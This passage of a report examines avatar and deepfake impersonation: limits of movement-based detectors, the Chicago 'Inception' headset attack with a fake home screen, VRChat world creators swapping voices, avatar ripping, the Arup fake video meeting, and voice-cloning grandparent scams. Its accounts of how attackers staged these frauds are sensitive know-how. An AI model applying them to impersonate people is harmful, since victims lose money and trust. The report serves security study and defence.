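| One suspicious clip and a second, equally good signal | 0.56 | 62 | 0.9% |
| Five suspicious clips in a row, with independent errors | 0.24 | 1 | 20% |
| Five in a row, if the detector misjudges the same people every time | 0.75 | 250 | 0.3% |

Repeating the check is quick, since five clips take less than ten seconds, but the gap between the last two rows is a problem. If the detector flags Daniel because he has a cold or because his face shows little expression, it will probably flag his next clip too, and the fifth alarm adds almost no evidence to the first.

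Real detectors seem to fall between these extremes. When Chapariniya and colleagues increased the number of frames from 16 to 64, the AUC rose from 81.3% to 87.7%. Under the bell-curve assumption, four times as much independent evidence would have raised it to about 96%. In the study by Samadi Vahdati and colleagues, performance rose from about 77% to 97% between 10 and 40 frames, then improved little.

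Errors also seem to cluster by person. Prashnani and colleagues found that their system did worse on people who show little emotion. In the 2026 Madrid tests on GAGAvatar clips, the graph network scored 88.9% for CREMA-D actors in their twenties and 69.6% for those aged 46 to 60. Judging by the number of clips, the older group was only two people, and another system did very well with them on a different generator, so the gap is weak evidence of an age effect. But it shows that a detector can fail badly on particular people. Someone whose face moves little, perhaps because of Parkinson's disease, might get false alarms every day or be unusually easy to impersonate.

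A second signal helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) extends the idea to cloned voices, where one person's speech drives a copy of another's voice and the driver's manner of speaking may come through. Errors in the motion and voice checks wouldn't be fully independent, since a tired owner both moves and talks differently. A digital signature from the owner's device would fail for quite different reasons.

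### Imitation and headsets

The impostors in Madrid were actors who said their own lines and did not try to imitate their targets. The researchers put another person's face on their performances. A real fraudster could study recordings of the target and copy mannerisms such as a crooked smile. Chapariniya and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who know which cues the detector uses.

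Software may also learn to imitate better than people do. Prashnani and colleagues mention generators designed to preserve the target's own style of movement. Given enough video of Daniel, such a program might turn Mark's expressions into Daniel's before they reach the avatar. This is only a prediction, but that would undermine the assumption behind all these movement detectors.

The actors also spoke set lines with prescribed emotions, which is not how people talk in meetings. GAGAvatar lost some fine detail too. In one of the researchers' examples, the avatar frowns less than its driver.

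No one in the Madrid experiment wore a headset, and the two-millimetre mouth errors in Bai and colleagues' headset tests might hide the small habits that a detector needs. Holograms on Meta's display glasses pose a more basic problem because a model animates them from the wearer's voice. The face shows the model's patterns of movement whoever is talking, so a detector would have to rely on traces of the wearer's speech.

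Headsets track the head and hands, and some track the eyes, which provides movement data that a webcam call lacks. Chapariniya and colleagues cite two headset studies, ExpressionAuth and FacialMotionID, that recognised people well from the facial signals that drive avatars. *Virtual(ly) me*, a demonstration at the University of Würzburg, comes closer to avatar spoofing. Visitors meet realistic avatars built from phone scans, software uses movement data to authenticate the person behind each avatar, and highlights around the avatar show its identity status.

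An avatar's owner can also help prove their identity. *A Large-Scale Study of Personal Identifiability of Virtual Reality Motion Over Time* (2023) points out that an authentication system can ask for a particular action, such as throwing a ball or nodding to music. Before a large payment, a system could ask Daniel to repeat the gesture he recorded at enrolment. This would be less intrusive than watching his face throughout every meeting, though Mark could rehearse a gesture he had seen.

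### The privacy cost

The movement data used to verify a user can also be used to track them. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data* (2023) describes a 1977 experiment in which six participants identified their friends 38% of the time from only eight moving markers on the body. The 2023 paper uses software to identify more than 50,000 headset users by their movement. *Versatile User Identification in Extended Reality using Pretrained Similarity-Learning* (2023) addresses how to recognise users the system was not trained on.

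This matters to people who use a cartoon avatar and a made-up name to hide their identity. Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 134 papers on the privacy of headset movement data and warn that people still move the same way when they change avatars. The headset maker gets the best data, and app developers can often request it. Other users can record the avatar and work out the person's movements from the recording, and the person may never find out. Movement data can also reveal health and demographic details. One collection of movement recordings from public uploads covers 105,000 people.

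Some of this leakage is avoidable. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (2026) tested ways to remove demographic traits from the stored templates that systems use to recognise people. For one voice system, software's accuracy at detecting a speaker's gender from the template fell from 86.1% to 52.1%, close to chance, with minimal effect on recognition. For one system that recognises people by their walk, accuracy at detecting gender fell only from 70.4% to 58.0%. But a template must still identify its owner to be useful for verification.

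It would therefore be safer to keep the template on the owner's headset, as Apple does with iris data, and send other people only the result of the check. That wouldn't stop anyone from recording the avatar. A stalker could use a long recording of Daniel's movements to recognize him when his avatar is a cartoon robot, and an impostor would need the same kind of recording to learn to move like him.

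## Impersonation inside VRChat

An impostor who takes over the target's own session does not need to copy the target's face or learn to move like them. *Inception Attacks* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an app, built at the University of Chicago, that sits unnoticed between a headset and its wearer. The app let the researchers pass on or replace what two people in VRChat said to each other, while both believed they were having an ordinary conversation.

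### A fake home screen

A headset's home screen is a virtual room with a menu of apps, where the wearer returns after closing an app. The Chicago app imitates that room and appears when the wearer leaves another app, expecting the home screen. From then on, whatever the wearer opens is either an imitation or something the attacker has chosen to allow.

The researchers used an imitation of the headset's web browser to make a real bank account appear to hold $10. They also changed a $1 transfer to $5 while the confirmation page still showed $1.

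Impersonating someone inside VRChat requires a second headset. Suppose Daniel's headset has the malicious app and he arranges to meet a colleague. Daniel is in an imitation of VRChat, while Mark, the attacker, uses the second headset to log in to the real one as Daniel. The colleague, whose own headset has not been tampered with, sees Daniel's usual avatar on his real account, but Mark controls the avatar and what she and Daniel hear from each other. The attack combines two of the routes to avatar spoofing, misuse of the owner's account and tampering with a headset, and a check of the account would find nothing wrong.

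Relaying the sound added a delay of 0.4 to 0.6 seconds in each direction. The researchers didn't relay the picture, so someone in Daniel's position would see the colleague's avatar making preset movements.

The attack mainly requires that the owner has switched on developer mode, a setting that allows apps from outside the official store, and that the malicious app gets onto the headset. The attacker never has to touch the device, but the owner has to approve a request that looks like those from harmless apps. Yang and colleagues consider the attack realistic because millions of people reportedly use developer mode and some business software requires it. *Augmenting Security and Privacy in the Virtual Realm* (Cayir, Acar and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier malware that also required developer mode, a program called Big Brother that waited on an infected computer for a headset in that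 mode and then recorded the headset's screen.

With developer mode off, an attacker would have to get a disguised app into the official store. This version of the attack is weaker because the controller's home button always returns the wearer to the real home screen.

All of this took place in a laboratory. In April 2024, Evans reported in *Researchers Discover Vulnerability in Virtual Reality Systems* that users had not yet experienced the attack.

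### Who noticed the fake home screen

The researchers tested the fake home screen on 27 people aged 20 to 30 from their own university. Nine used headsets daily or weekly, ten had used one several times and eight never had. Each participant explored some apps, then opened the browser to rate them on an online form that also asked for their university ID. They then repeated the task, but by the time they reached the second form, the malicious app had taken over and they were typing their ID into an imitation of the browser.

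All 27 participants gave their ID, and 26 showed no suspicion. The exception, a daily user, said he would probably have investigated if he hadn't been in a study.

After the researchers explained the attack, 14 participants recalled differences between the two rounds, such as a shorter pointer beam or a home screen that no longer showed recently used apps. The other 13 had noticed nothing. Of the 14, all but the suspicious participant had put the differences down to ordinary glitches.

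Regular users were better at spotting differences. Seven of the nine recalled one, compared with seven of the other 18. But they were also used to glitches and frequent updates, so they had an innocent explanation for what they noticed. One said he would have assumed the company had changed something.

The result probably exaggerates how easily people would fall for the attack elsewhere. University researchers had handed over the headset, and the form asked for an ID that the university had issued, so participants had little reason to be wary and might have felt awkward about objecting. Only one of the 27 participants was suspicious, but a sample that small would be compatible with a true suspicion rate as high as 19%, even if it had been a random sample of headset users.

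### Talking to a hijacked interviewer

Another experiment put participants in the colleague's position. Twelve people aged 23 to 31 each entered a virtual beach cabin in VRChat, where an interviewer's avatar joined them and asked four simple questions, such as how often they used headsets. The interviewer was in another room, wearing the hijacked headset. A researcher playing the attacker passed on the interviewer's live voice for two questions. For the other two, participants heard recordings the interviewer made in advance.

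Ten of the twelve participants suspected nothing. None of the eight who had no special familiarity with the interviewer mentioned anything odd. The two who became suspicious were among the four who spoke with the interviewer every day. One had asked for a question to be clarified and got no reply, because the attacker had no suitable recording. The other found a recorded response too generic and indifferent. The remaining two acquaintances noticed that the sound had become slightly clearer but did not become suspicious.

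If familiarity made no difference, the chance that both suspicious people would belong to that group of four is:

4/12 × 3/11 = 1/11 ≈ 9%

That is weak evidence. The pattern is clearer for noticing anything at all, since all four acquaintances noticed something and none of the other eight did. Chance alone would produce that split only once in 495 times. But a stranger who made the same request would also have been puzzled when it went unanswered. So knowing someone well seems to help a little, and asking an unexpected question may help at least as much.

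None of the participants had a photorealistic face to rely on. They expected an interviewer, and one appeared where the researchers had sent them. In the browser experiment, several people said they had repeated what they did the first time. Context and habit were enough for participants to trust what they encountered, and a lifelike face would presumably have given them another reason to do so.

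The VRChat experiment was also a real, though staged, case of avatar spoofing. In this set-up, whoever wears the attacker's headset imitates the target's movements, so the participants were watching an avatar controlled by an impostor. The paper reports no complaints about how it moved. But VRChat avatars often show little of a person's facial movement, so a photorealistic avatar might make an impostor easier to detect.

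The participants failed to notice a switch from live to recorded speech, but the recordings were in the interviewer's own voice and contained questions the interviewer would have asked anyway. Missing that switch is a smaller mistake than believing a false request for money or a confidential contract. However, a cloned voice, unlike a recording, could answer questions, and Yang and colleagues expected attackers to have convincing cloned voices soon.

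### Why headsets lack visible security signs

In a headset, a single app can fill the wearer's entire view, leaving the system nowhere to mark what is genuine. Yang and colleagues trace this to the aim of full immersion, which a permanent security icon would disturb. Web browsers, by contrast, show the address of the open site, and recent versions of Android stop apps from covering a phone's status bar. Headsets also have no equivalent of the certificates that let a browser check it has reached the right website.

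Cayir and colleagues looked at 30 devices and found PINs, unlock patterns, iris scans and encrypted connections. These protections control who can use a headset and secure data on its way to a server, but they don't show the wearer which app is drawing the room.

An icon alone wouldn't solve the problem, because a malicious app could draw the same icon. For phones, researchers have proposed showing a secret picture next to the name of the app in use, so that a fake screen without the picture would stand out. Something similar might work in a headset if the system reserved a small area that no app could cover or read, though this would make the experience somewhat less immersive.

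Yang and colleagues propose several defences and are frank about their drawbacks.

| Defence | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|
| Remove developer mode | Owners and businesses lose useful features, and a disguised app could still come through the official store |
| Test store apps and their updates more strictly | Thorough testing needs people to try the apps by hand |
| Require certificates and check when one app opens another | An attacker might obtain a certificate or get around the check |
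| Detect unusual behaviour automatically | Headset performance varies so much that false alarms are likely |
| Restart the headset regularly | This interrupts the wearer and leaves the malicious app installed |
| Teach users about the attack | People tend to take small oddities for glitches |

Stricter store testing and checks between apps seem the most worthwhile measures, because neither relies on the wearer noticing anything. Restarting is the simplest step an owner can take alone, but it stops the attack only until something triggers it again.

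The researchers told Meta about the attack and possible defences before publishing, and say Meta responded positively. ISPR's *VR headsets can be hacked with an Inception-style attack* (2024) quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying the company planned to review the findings. Neither response mentions a specific fix, and it is unclear whether Meta has since made one.

### The same trick without a hacked headset

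A newer attack achieves part of this without developer mode or a malicious app. VRChat's users build the virtual "worlds" where they meet, and a world's creator can control how visitors hear one another. This control has legitimate uses, such as letting a whole crowd hear a speaker on a stage. In *Omniscience for the Masses*, Mengascini, Aurelio and colleagues (2026) at the German research centre CISPA used this control to silence one visitor in a conversation and let the other person hear the creator's voice instead.

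The attack also worked on the gaming platform Roblox, where the researchers could add a false sign that the silenced person was speaking. It didn't work on Spatial, Frame or Meta's Horizon Worlds, because they don't give creators enough control over sound.

Mengascini and colleagues report that their test accounts showed no visible or audible sign of the attack. But they used only their own accounts, in private or unlisted worlds, so nobody outside the team could have become suspicious. People in a real conversation might notice the attack quite quickly. VRChat ties each voice to the speaker's avatar, so the false voice might come from the wrong direction unless the attacker stood close to the target. The silenced person would also find that the answers no longer fitted what they had said. The attacker also has to follow the conversation and pick the right moment, which the researchers couldn't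 automate.

Still, this attack is easier to prepare than the Chicago one, because the attacker only has to get people to visit a world. VRChat lets users make worlds public once they have been active enough, which Mengascini and colleagues consider a low barrier. They found that such platforms' published review rules cover offensive content but barely cover what a world's code does to its visitors. They didn't submit a malicious world for public release, because it could have harmed real users, so they don't know whether a reviewer would have caught one.

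Roblox replied that the problem did not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. Meta responded similarly, arguing that creators learn nothing they couldn't learn by standing near people. This addresses the paper's eavesdropping attacks but not a creator speaking in someone else's place. Creators can do that in VRChat, which did not reply, but not in Horizon Worlds.

The researchers suggest identity checks for creators, permission requests, and fixed limits that no creator can override. Identity checks would discourage the amateur creators these platforms depend on, and people soon learn to click through frequent requests. A fixed rule that no world may swap one person's voice for another's would be narrower and leave most worlds unchanged. Until such a rule exists, people with something confidential to discuss are safer in a world whose creator they trust.

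### Copied avatars and similar names

Someone can impersonate another VRChat user without hacking a conversation, by wearing a copy of that user's avatar and picking a similar name. *Grand Theft Avatar*, a January 2018 article by Pan Diman in a VRChat community newsletter, describes anonymous "shapeshifters" who did this. A user called Nova ran into a stranger wearing an avatar with clothes custom-made for Nova. According to the article, dozens of others had seen shapeshifters.

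These are users' own accounts in a fan publication, but they describe actual incidents, unlike the laboratory attacks. In the part of the record that is available, users mostly describe annoyance and the loss of something unique, with no sign of fraud aimed at money or secrets.

A VRChat update in December 2018 made some copying easier by letting users clone avatars they saw on others. Some people objected. Pan Diman reported the following month that a user called Gunter had learned that several strangers were wearing his avatar. Others liked the feature, including one user who had opposed it at first but felt good when he saw how happy people were to copy him.

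Copying an avatar's files without permission, known as ripping, is harder to stop. VRChat said in its *Developer Update* (2022) that ripping had fallen massively since late July but would never disappear. It gave no figures, and it kept almost all of its countermeasures secret to avoid helping people get around them. VRChat had also introduced an anti-cheat system that year, which may explain part of the fall.

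Avatars can be stolen because their data has to reach other people's devices before those people can see them. A user called kazy (2023) wrote on VRChat's forum that somebody can rip anything a graphics chip can draw. Wilson and colleagues feared the same kind of leak for photorealistic avatars. Their prediction is more believable because VRChat users have taken other people's avatars for years despite the company's efforts to stop them.

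Redeker, Pfannenschmidt and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Trust and Safety in Social XR* that impersonation is harder in three dimensions than on a social network because the impostor must reproduce a whole body, a voice and a way of moving. This is true of a realistic double, but an impostor can copy the whole body of a cartoon avatar in one file, and someone who has never heard the owner speak can't tell that the voice is different.

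### Stolen artwork and false identity

People who complain about copied avatars confuse ripping, which is stealing an artist's work, with impersonation, which is misleading others about who is present. Either can happen without the other, and they need different remedies.

| What happens | Stolen artwork? | False identity? | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger wears a ripped avatar under their own name | Yes | Usually not | Copyright complaint |
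| A stranger wears a ripped avatar under the owner's name or a similar one | Yes | Yes | Copyright complaint and impersonation report |
| A stranger uses a free public avatar that the target also wears, and a similar name | No | Yes | Impersonation report |
| An attacker operates the target's real account, as in Chicago | No | Yes | Securing the headset and account |

Copyright law may not help someone who is impersonated, even with a ripped copy of their own avatar, because they often don't own the rights to it. *Entertainers Between Real and Virtual* (2025) discusses this problem for VTubers, livestreamers who perform as animated characters. An illustrator, a modeller, the performer and sometimes a company all contribute to such an avatar, and a performer who leaves the company may have to give it up. The company might then be within its rights to hire someone else to play the character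 without telling viewers, who could mistake the new performer for the old one. The paper calls for research into telling an avatar's human operators apart from bots and from other people.

In its copyright policy, VRChat promises to remove infringing material quickly after a valid complaint under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), and to close repeat offenders' accounts in appropriate cases. In *Automatically Link DMCA Takedowns to Repeat Copyright Infringer Enforcement*, a post on VRChat's feedback site, a user complains that a successful takedown doesn't reliably count against the offender, so the artist may have to file a separate report. In another post, *Automatically Provide a Copy of the DMCA Takedown Notice to the Owner*, a user whose content was taken down says VRChat never gave them the complaint. Both accounts are one-sided, but if they are right, the process frustrates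 artists and makes it hard for people to contest a mistaken or malicious claim.

Redeker and colleagues compared the policies of VRChat and Horizon Worlds and found VRChat's more explicit about impersonation. VRChat bans posing as another user, a community or someone in authority, and its terms also forbid lying about one's age. Meta, which runs Horizon Worlds, has a general ban on impersonation and advises people to label parody and role-play clearly.

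According to VRChat's *Safety Resources*, a user reports someone by clicking on their avatar, opening the profile behind it and giving a reason. The report is therefore tied to the account, which matters when two people look identical. Opening the profile is also a quick way to check identity, because copying an avatar doesn't copy its owner's profile. VRChat also marks a user's friends, and an impostor on a new account would lack that mark. Neither check would have helped in the Chicago experiment, where the attacker used the real account.

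Other safeguards provide less evidence of who a user is. VRChat gives users visible trust ranks, and by default it mutes users with the lowest rank and shows them as a standard robot, but a high rank doesn't verify identity. Paying subscribers can have an outside company confirm that they are adults, but other users see only their age status. Mengascini and colleagues note that users can change their names only every 90 days, which slows down someone imitating one person after another but doesn't stop an impostor from opening a new account under a similar name.

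In *Our Commitment to Enhance User Trust and Safety*, VRChat has since announced a larger safety team and a new internal framework for applying its rules from September 2025, while leaving the core rules unchanged. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has reduced impersonation, since Redeker and colleagues found that neither VRChat nor Meta gives access to figures on how well its moderation works.

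## The Arup video-meeting fraud

The impostors in VRChat apparently took no money. The best-known theft by fake colleagues happened in an ordinary video meeting, without headsets. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent fraudsters HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) after a meeting in which every other participant was fake.

### From the first message to the discovery

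The employee worked in the finance department. In mid-January he received a message that seemed to come from Arup's chief financial officer in the UK, saying he was needed for a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. Chen and Hu recount in *Deep sham* (2024) that he had doubts but agreed to join a video conference. There he saw the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and his suspicion faded.

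*HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*, in The Standard, has the fullest description of the meeting. The message had invited the employee to an encrypted meeting with four to six members of staff. The fake chief financial officer spent most of it giving investment instructions, told him to send money to different accounts, and ended the meeting in a hurry. More payment instructions followed by instant message. Within a week the employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, averaging about $1.7 million each.

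The employee discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with head office, Dezeen reported. If he had contacted head office before the first transfer, Arup would probably have lost nothing. The police received a report on 29 January and described the case to the press on 4 February without naming Arup. The firm's name became public in May.

### Recorded colleagues

Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan told reporters that the deepfakes in the meeting were recordings and did not converse with the employee, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, confirms that the fraudsters recorded the meeting in advance and ended it under a pretext.

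The fraudsters used video and audio that anyone could find on YouTube. How they altered it is less certain, but both reported methods produce a recording. Chan believed they had downloaded videos and added fake voices, according to Tech Monitor, while China Daily (2024) described real people's faces laid over other footage.

The police also said that the fraudsters had used one-to-one video conferences with Hong Kong staff to make the story more believable, and it is unclear whether anyone answered questions live in those. There is good evidence that in the group meeting the fraudsters never had to keep a false face convincing while replying to somebody. The case is therefore weak evidence of how convincing a live avatar would be, but it does show that a very large fraud can succeed without one.

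### What became of the money

Arup (2024) put the total cost at £25.4 million. The stolen money was worth about £20 million at the time, so most of the rest was presumably the cost of dealing with the fraud. In Arup's *Financial Statement 2024* (2025), the chair, Jerome Frost, writes that the criminals used "fake voice, signatures and images". The mention of signatures suggests that they also used forged documents to back up the fake faces.

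Arup's *Financial Statements and Reports* for the following year describe the fraud as social engineering, or manipulating a person instead of breaking into a computer. Outside experts investigated, and management concluded that the fraud was an isolated incident and that the firm's systems were intact. The accounts' note on the fraud mentions only the end of Arup's own review, although the trade magazine Building reported that the accounts treated the fraud as resolved. The note lists no further cost and no recovery for the year to March 2025.

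The police had made no arrest by February 2024 and were still investigating that June. As of December 2026, there is no public sign of an arrest or recovered money. Victims sometimes recover money from this kind of fraud. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes one such case, which also involved digital impersonation.

### Why the meeting overcame his doubt

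The employee had been right to distrust the message. The meeting seemed to confirm that the message was genuine, because the people on the screen looked like people he knew. But the fraudsters had arranged the meeting too, so it was not an independent check.

Several faces were more persuasive than one because real colleagues could have objected to a strange payment, so their silence would have been some reassurance. On this call, silence was no evidence that the payment was legitimate, because the same fraudsters had supplied every face.

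The recording couldn't respond to interruptions, but the authority of the people the fraudsters impersonated hid this weakness. Tyler Chan Chi-wing, a senior inspector in the Hong Kong police, said that fraudsters pose as supervisors because subordinates generally don't interrupt them. A recording can imitate a busy executive who gives orders and leaves, and the hurried ending left no time for questions.

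Secrecy contributed most to the loss because it gave the employee a reason not to mention the payments to anyone outside the meeting. The rush ended with the call, but the transfers took up to a week, and he could have contacted head office on any of those days. It is therefore hard to blame the loss on the quality of the deepfake alone.

### Later frauds against businesses

Several publicly reported deepfake frauds against businesses used fakes that were recorded or possibly live, but live face swapping is not certain in any of the business cases covered here.

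| Case | How the fake appeared | Live or recorded? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong finance companies, 2022–23 | Face-swapping software in online loan applications | Unclear | HK$200,000 |
| Arup, January 2024 | Group video meeting | Recorded | HK$200 million |
| Multinational trading company in Hong Kong, May 2024 | Video meeting of nearly 30 minutes | Probably recorded | Nearly HK$4 million |
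| WPP, an advertising firm, May 2024 | Deepfake of the chief executive | Unclear | None, as the attempt failed |
| Companies in a US indictment, 2024–26 | Phone or video calls from a fake chief executive | Unclear | About $129 million, allegedly |

The trading company's case closely resembles Arup's. A WhatsApp message from a supposed chief financial officer in the UK led to a video meeting, where police believe the fraudster played altered public videos. The case also shows that a recording can go undetected for nearly half an hour.

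The American case is much larger. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse three men of targeting thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. An email from the supposed chief executive asked an employee, often in accounting, for help with a confidential transaction. In the phone or video call that followed, AI imitated the executive's voice and sometimes his image. The employee then had to contact a supposed lawyer at a major firm, also impersonated by the group, who gave the payment instructions.

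An employee who wanted a second opinion got it from the fake lawyer, who was part of the same fraud. One defendant allegedly kept a script for these calls, with lines to persuade victims not to talk to their colleagues, according to Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026), whose headline figure is in Australian dollars. Among the alleged victims, a hospital system in Missouri lost $4.8 million and a British financial technology company lost $11.6 million.

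Police arrested the three in Spain and the UK between June and September 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). (The US government now calls AI "super intelligence", following an order from President Trump.) Extradition requests are pending, and no court has tested the allegations.

Live face swapping is better documented in fraud against private individuals. *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026) describes a ring that Hong Kong police broke up in October 2024. Its victims saw a woman with an AI-made face on video calls. Such a fraud depends on conversation, so the faces were very probably live. That month, The Record reported that the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime had found more than ten suppliers selling deepfake software on Telegram specifically to criminal groups in Southeast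 Asia. A gang could therefore buy the tools to use live faces against a company.

Failed attempts like the one on WPP are probably underreported, since a company that loses nothing has little reason to publicise the attempt. So nobody knows what share of these frauds succeeds.

Total losses are hard to establish too. Stone cites the FBI's internet crime report for 2025, which lists 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of nearly $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for more than $632 million of that, which leaves roughly $260 million for every other kind, including fraud against businesses. The count depends on victims knowing that AI was involved and reporting it.

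Figures from companies that sell protection can give a very different impression from police figures. Sumsub, which sells identity checks, announced a tenfold rise in deepfake cases in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2024. The Hong Kong police, who began counting deepfake frauds separately in 2023, had recorded three by the end of May 2024. Both could be accurate, because Sumsub presumably counts suspected fakes that its customers' checks pick up, most of which never become police cases. A tenfold rise in its count therefore doesn't mean that frauds like the one at Arup rose tenfold.

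### The same fraud in a headset meeting

No known fraud like Arup's has used headsets, so what follows is a prediction. It assumes that the employee's colleagues appear to him as photorealistic, three-dimensional avatars.

| | Video meeting | Headset meeting | Who benefits from the headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must copy | Faces and voices, which a recording can supply | Faces, voices and natural reactions to others in the room | Defender |
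| Visible faults | A computer-made face is suspicious | Honest avatars have faults too | Attacker |
| Second channel | A phone within reach | A phone that may be out of sight | Attacker, slightly |
| What the platform knows | Sometimes only a typed name | An account, and perhaps an enrolled face | Defender, if users can see it |

A recording would still be of some use in a headset. In a system like Meta's Codec Avatars, the viewer's position is a separate input, so a replayed series of expression codes would produce a face that looks right from every side. But the recorded avatars would not respond when the employee moved or spoke. People who share a room, even a virtual one, turn towards whoever is talking and make way for each other, so four to six colleagues who ignored him would look very odd. The fraudsters would need a person or a capable program to control at least the avatar giving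 the orders in real time. The silent colleagues might be convincing with only nods and glances.

They would also need avatars of all these people. Kim and colleagues can build an avatar from a single portrait, but so far only in a laboratory. YouTube clips were enough to make the deepfakes used against Arup.

Visual flaws would help the employee less. In its reply to the legislator, the Hong Kong government passes on police advice to ask a suspicious caller to turn their head and to watch for anything abnormal. A recording fails this test because it can't respond to the request, and a live face swap may fail because the false face can slip as the head turns. An avatar built as a complete head should turn without slipping, whoever is controlling it. Small flaws would prove little, since legitimate users' avatars have them too.

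In a headset, questions work better than visual tests. Hong Kong's investor-education body, IFEC (2025), repeats police advice to use a code word agreed in advance or to switch to another language and watch the reaction. Both test the person controlling the avatar rather than its face. The code word is the stronger test, because a live translation program could help an impostor respond in the other language.

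A headset may also make it harder to check with someone outside the meeting. In a fully virtual scene, the wearer can't see a phone on the desk or a colleague walking past. He could open a messaging app inside the headset, but Yang and colleagues showed, using a fake home screen, that a malicious app can imitate other apps there, so a separate phone is safer. This matters most for information a person might give away during the meeting, such as a password or a confidential document. It makes little difference for payments like Arup's, because the employee had up to a week outside the meeting and presumably made the transfers on an ordinary computer.

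Accounts give the defender the biggest advantage. In many video meetings, a guest can join through a link under any name, but a photorealistic avatar normally belongs to an account whose owner went through enrolment. Apple can also tie a Persona to its owner's iris. If the meeting showed that the chief financial officer's avatar came from an account opened last week, outside the company, that might stop the fraud. But the platform has to show this where the employee will see it, and it won't help if the fraudster has taken over the real account.

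The accounts and the need for live reactions would probably make the Arup fraud harder to repeat in a true headset meeting than in a video call. But fraudsters can avoid both obstacles by joining an ordinary video call and claiming to be wearing a headset.

A company can protect itself against either version by paying a new account only after an employee has phoned the person who asked, on a number the company already had. A number supplied with the request could lead to the fraudsters, who in the American indictment were ready to play the lawyer too. The rule also has to apply to secret and urgent payments ordered by the chief financial officer, because those are what a fraudster will ask for.

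## Cloned voices and fraud against older people

One familiar voice on the phone may be enough to defraud a grandparent, without a meeting full of fake colleagues. Around spring 2025, an elderly woman surnamed Ding, in the Chinese city of Huangshi, answered her landline and heard what sounded exactly like her grandson in tears. He said he had accidentally injured a classmate and needed 40,000 yuan (about $5,500) to settle the matter privately, and that the classmate's father would come to collect it. Cao (2026), in *Grandparents top AI swindlers' list*, reports that a man surnamed Wu then came to her door and phoned the "grandson" in front of her to remove any doubt. Ding lost 20,000 yuan. As at Arup, the fraudsters themselves had provided the victim's way of verifying the story.

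Two other elderly residents fell for Wu's story and realised the truth only after talking to their families. In November 2025, a court sentenced him to two years and one month in prison for fraud.

The verdict is stronger evidence of fraud than of voice cloning. Cao reports that AI had cloned the grandson's voice, and the court warned about AI mimicry, but Cao doesn't explain how anyone established that the voice was cloned. The court may not have needed to decide this. The lawyer 孟 (2026) explains in *当“孙子”的脸可以伪造* that under Chinese law, posing as a relative to get money is fraud whatever technology the criminal uses.

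It is also unclear in other cases whether the voice was cloned. In November 2026, a court in Gaoyou jailed the organiser of a fraud in which a gang used AI voice-changing to pose as a grandson and took 50,000 yuan, according to 荔枝新闻's *AI变声装外孙上门取现骗老人5万，主犯获刑3年* (2026). But software can make a caller sound like a young man without copying a particular person's voice. In Florida, Sharon Brightwell lost $15,000 after hearing what she called her daughter's "crying voice", according to FOX 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*. The evidence for cloning in her case is that she recognised the voice.

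A frightened listener can also mistake a stranger's voice for a relative's without any cloning. US prosecutors accuse a ring in Montreal of taking more than $21 million from elderly Americans between summer 2021 and June 2024, according to USA Today's *Scammers accused of preying upon worried grandparents. What happened?* (2025). The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, says only that the ring "allegedly" used voice cloning. The alleged fraud began before convincing clones were cheap, so at least some of the early calls probably relied on acting.

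### How a short recording becomes a clone

Cloning software separates a voice from its words, much as an avatar system separates a face from its expressions. As *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains, an encoder captures the voice's main characteristics and a decoder applies them to new speech. That speech can come from typed text or a recording of another person. If the software is fast enough, a criminal can speak and answer questions in a relative's voice.

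A lawyer quoted by Cao says fraudsters need only a few seconds of speech from a short-video site to clone a voice. Experts consulted by 台灣事實查核中心 for *【事實釐清】網傳「接到陌生電話不要先講話,不出聲要直接掛掉,AI會蒐集民眾聲音」?* (2024) said it takes five to ten seconds of continuous speech. They thought a "hello" or two over a poor phone line was unlikely to be enough, and told people not to worry about answering strangers' calls. Police in the Chinese city of Yangzhou now advise staying silent for the first few seconds of a call. Cloning has improved since 2024, so the police may be right, but a video that a relative has already posted is much better material than a "hello".

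Besides cloning a voice, fraudsters have to know whose grandmother they are calling. Gao Shan of the Beijing police told Cao that fraudsters usually obtain personal information illegally and call landlines, which often don't show the caller's number.

### Whether listeners can hear the difference

In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) ran a listening experiment with 1,290 people and the voices of 100 American public figures. Listeners heard a real recording of one speaker, then a second recording, and judged whether both came from the same person. The recordings lasted 11.6 seconds on average. A commercial text-to-speech system made the voice clones, which spoke sentences taken at random from podcasts.

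| Second recording | Answers of "same person" |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| A different real recording of the same person | 69% |
| A clone of that person | 59% |
| A real recording of somebody else | 26% |
| A clone of somebody else | 27% |

The "somebody else" always had the same gender, age bracket and broad speech background as the first speaker, so these were fairly hard comparisons. Even so, listeners usually told two people apart. They had much more trouble separating a person from that person's clone. Dividing the percentages shows how much an answer of "same person" is worth as evidence that the voice is genuine:

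Genuine voice against somebody else's: 69 / 26 ≈ 2.7

Genuine voice against a clone: 69 / 59 ≈ 1.2

A value of 1 would make the answer useless. So a grandmother who thinks "that's him" has some reason to rule out an ordinary stranger, but almost none to rule out a cloned voice.

This extrapolates from an experiment that differed from her situation in important ways. In 78% of the judgments, the listener could not name the first speaker. Tang and Groh cite earlier research showing that people who know a voice are less likely to mistake two genuine recordings of it for different speakers. Familiarity might also help them detect a bad clone, but it might make them more willing to excuse its flaws. Participants also did not hear a relative sobbing over a landline. Crying changes a voice, which gives the listener an innocent explanation for anything that sounds odd.

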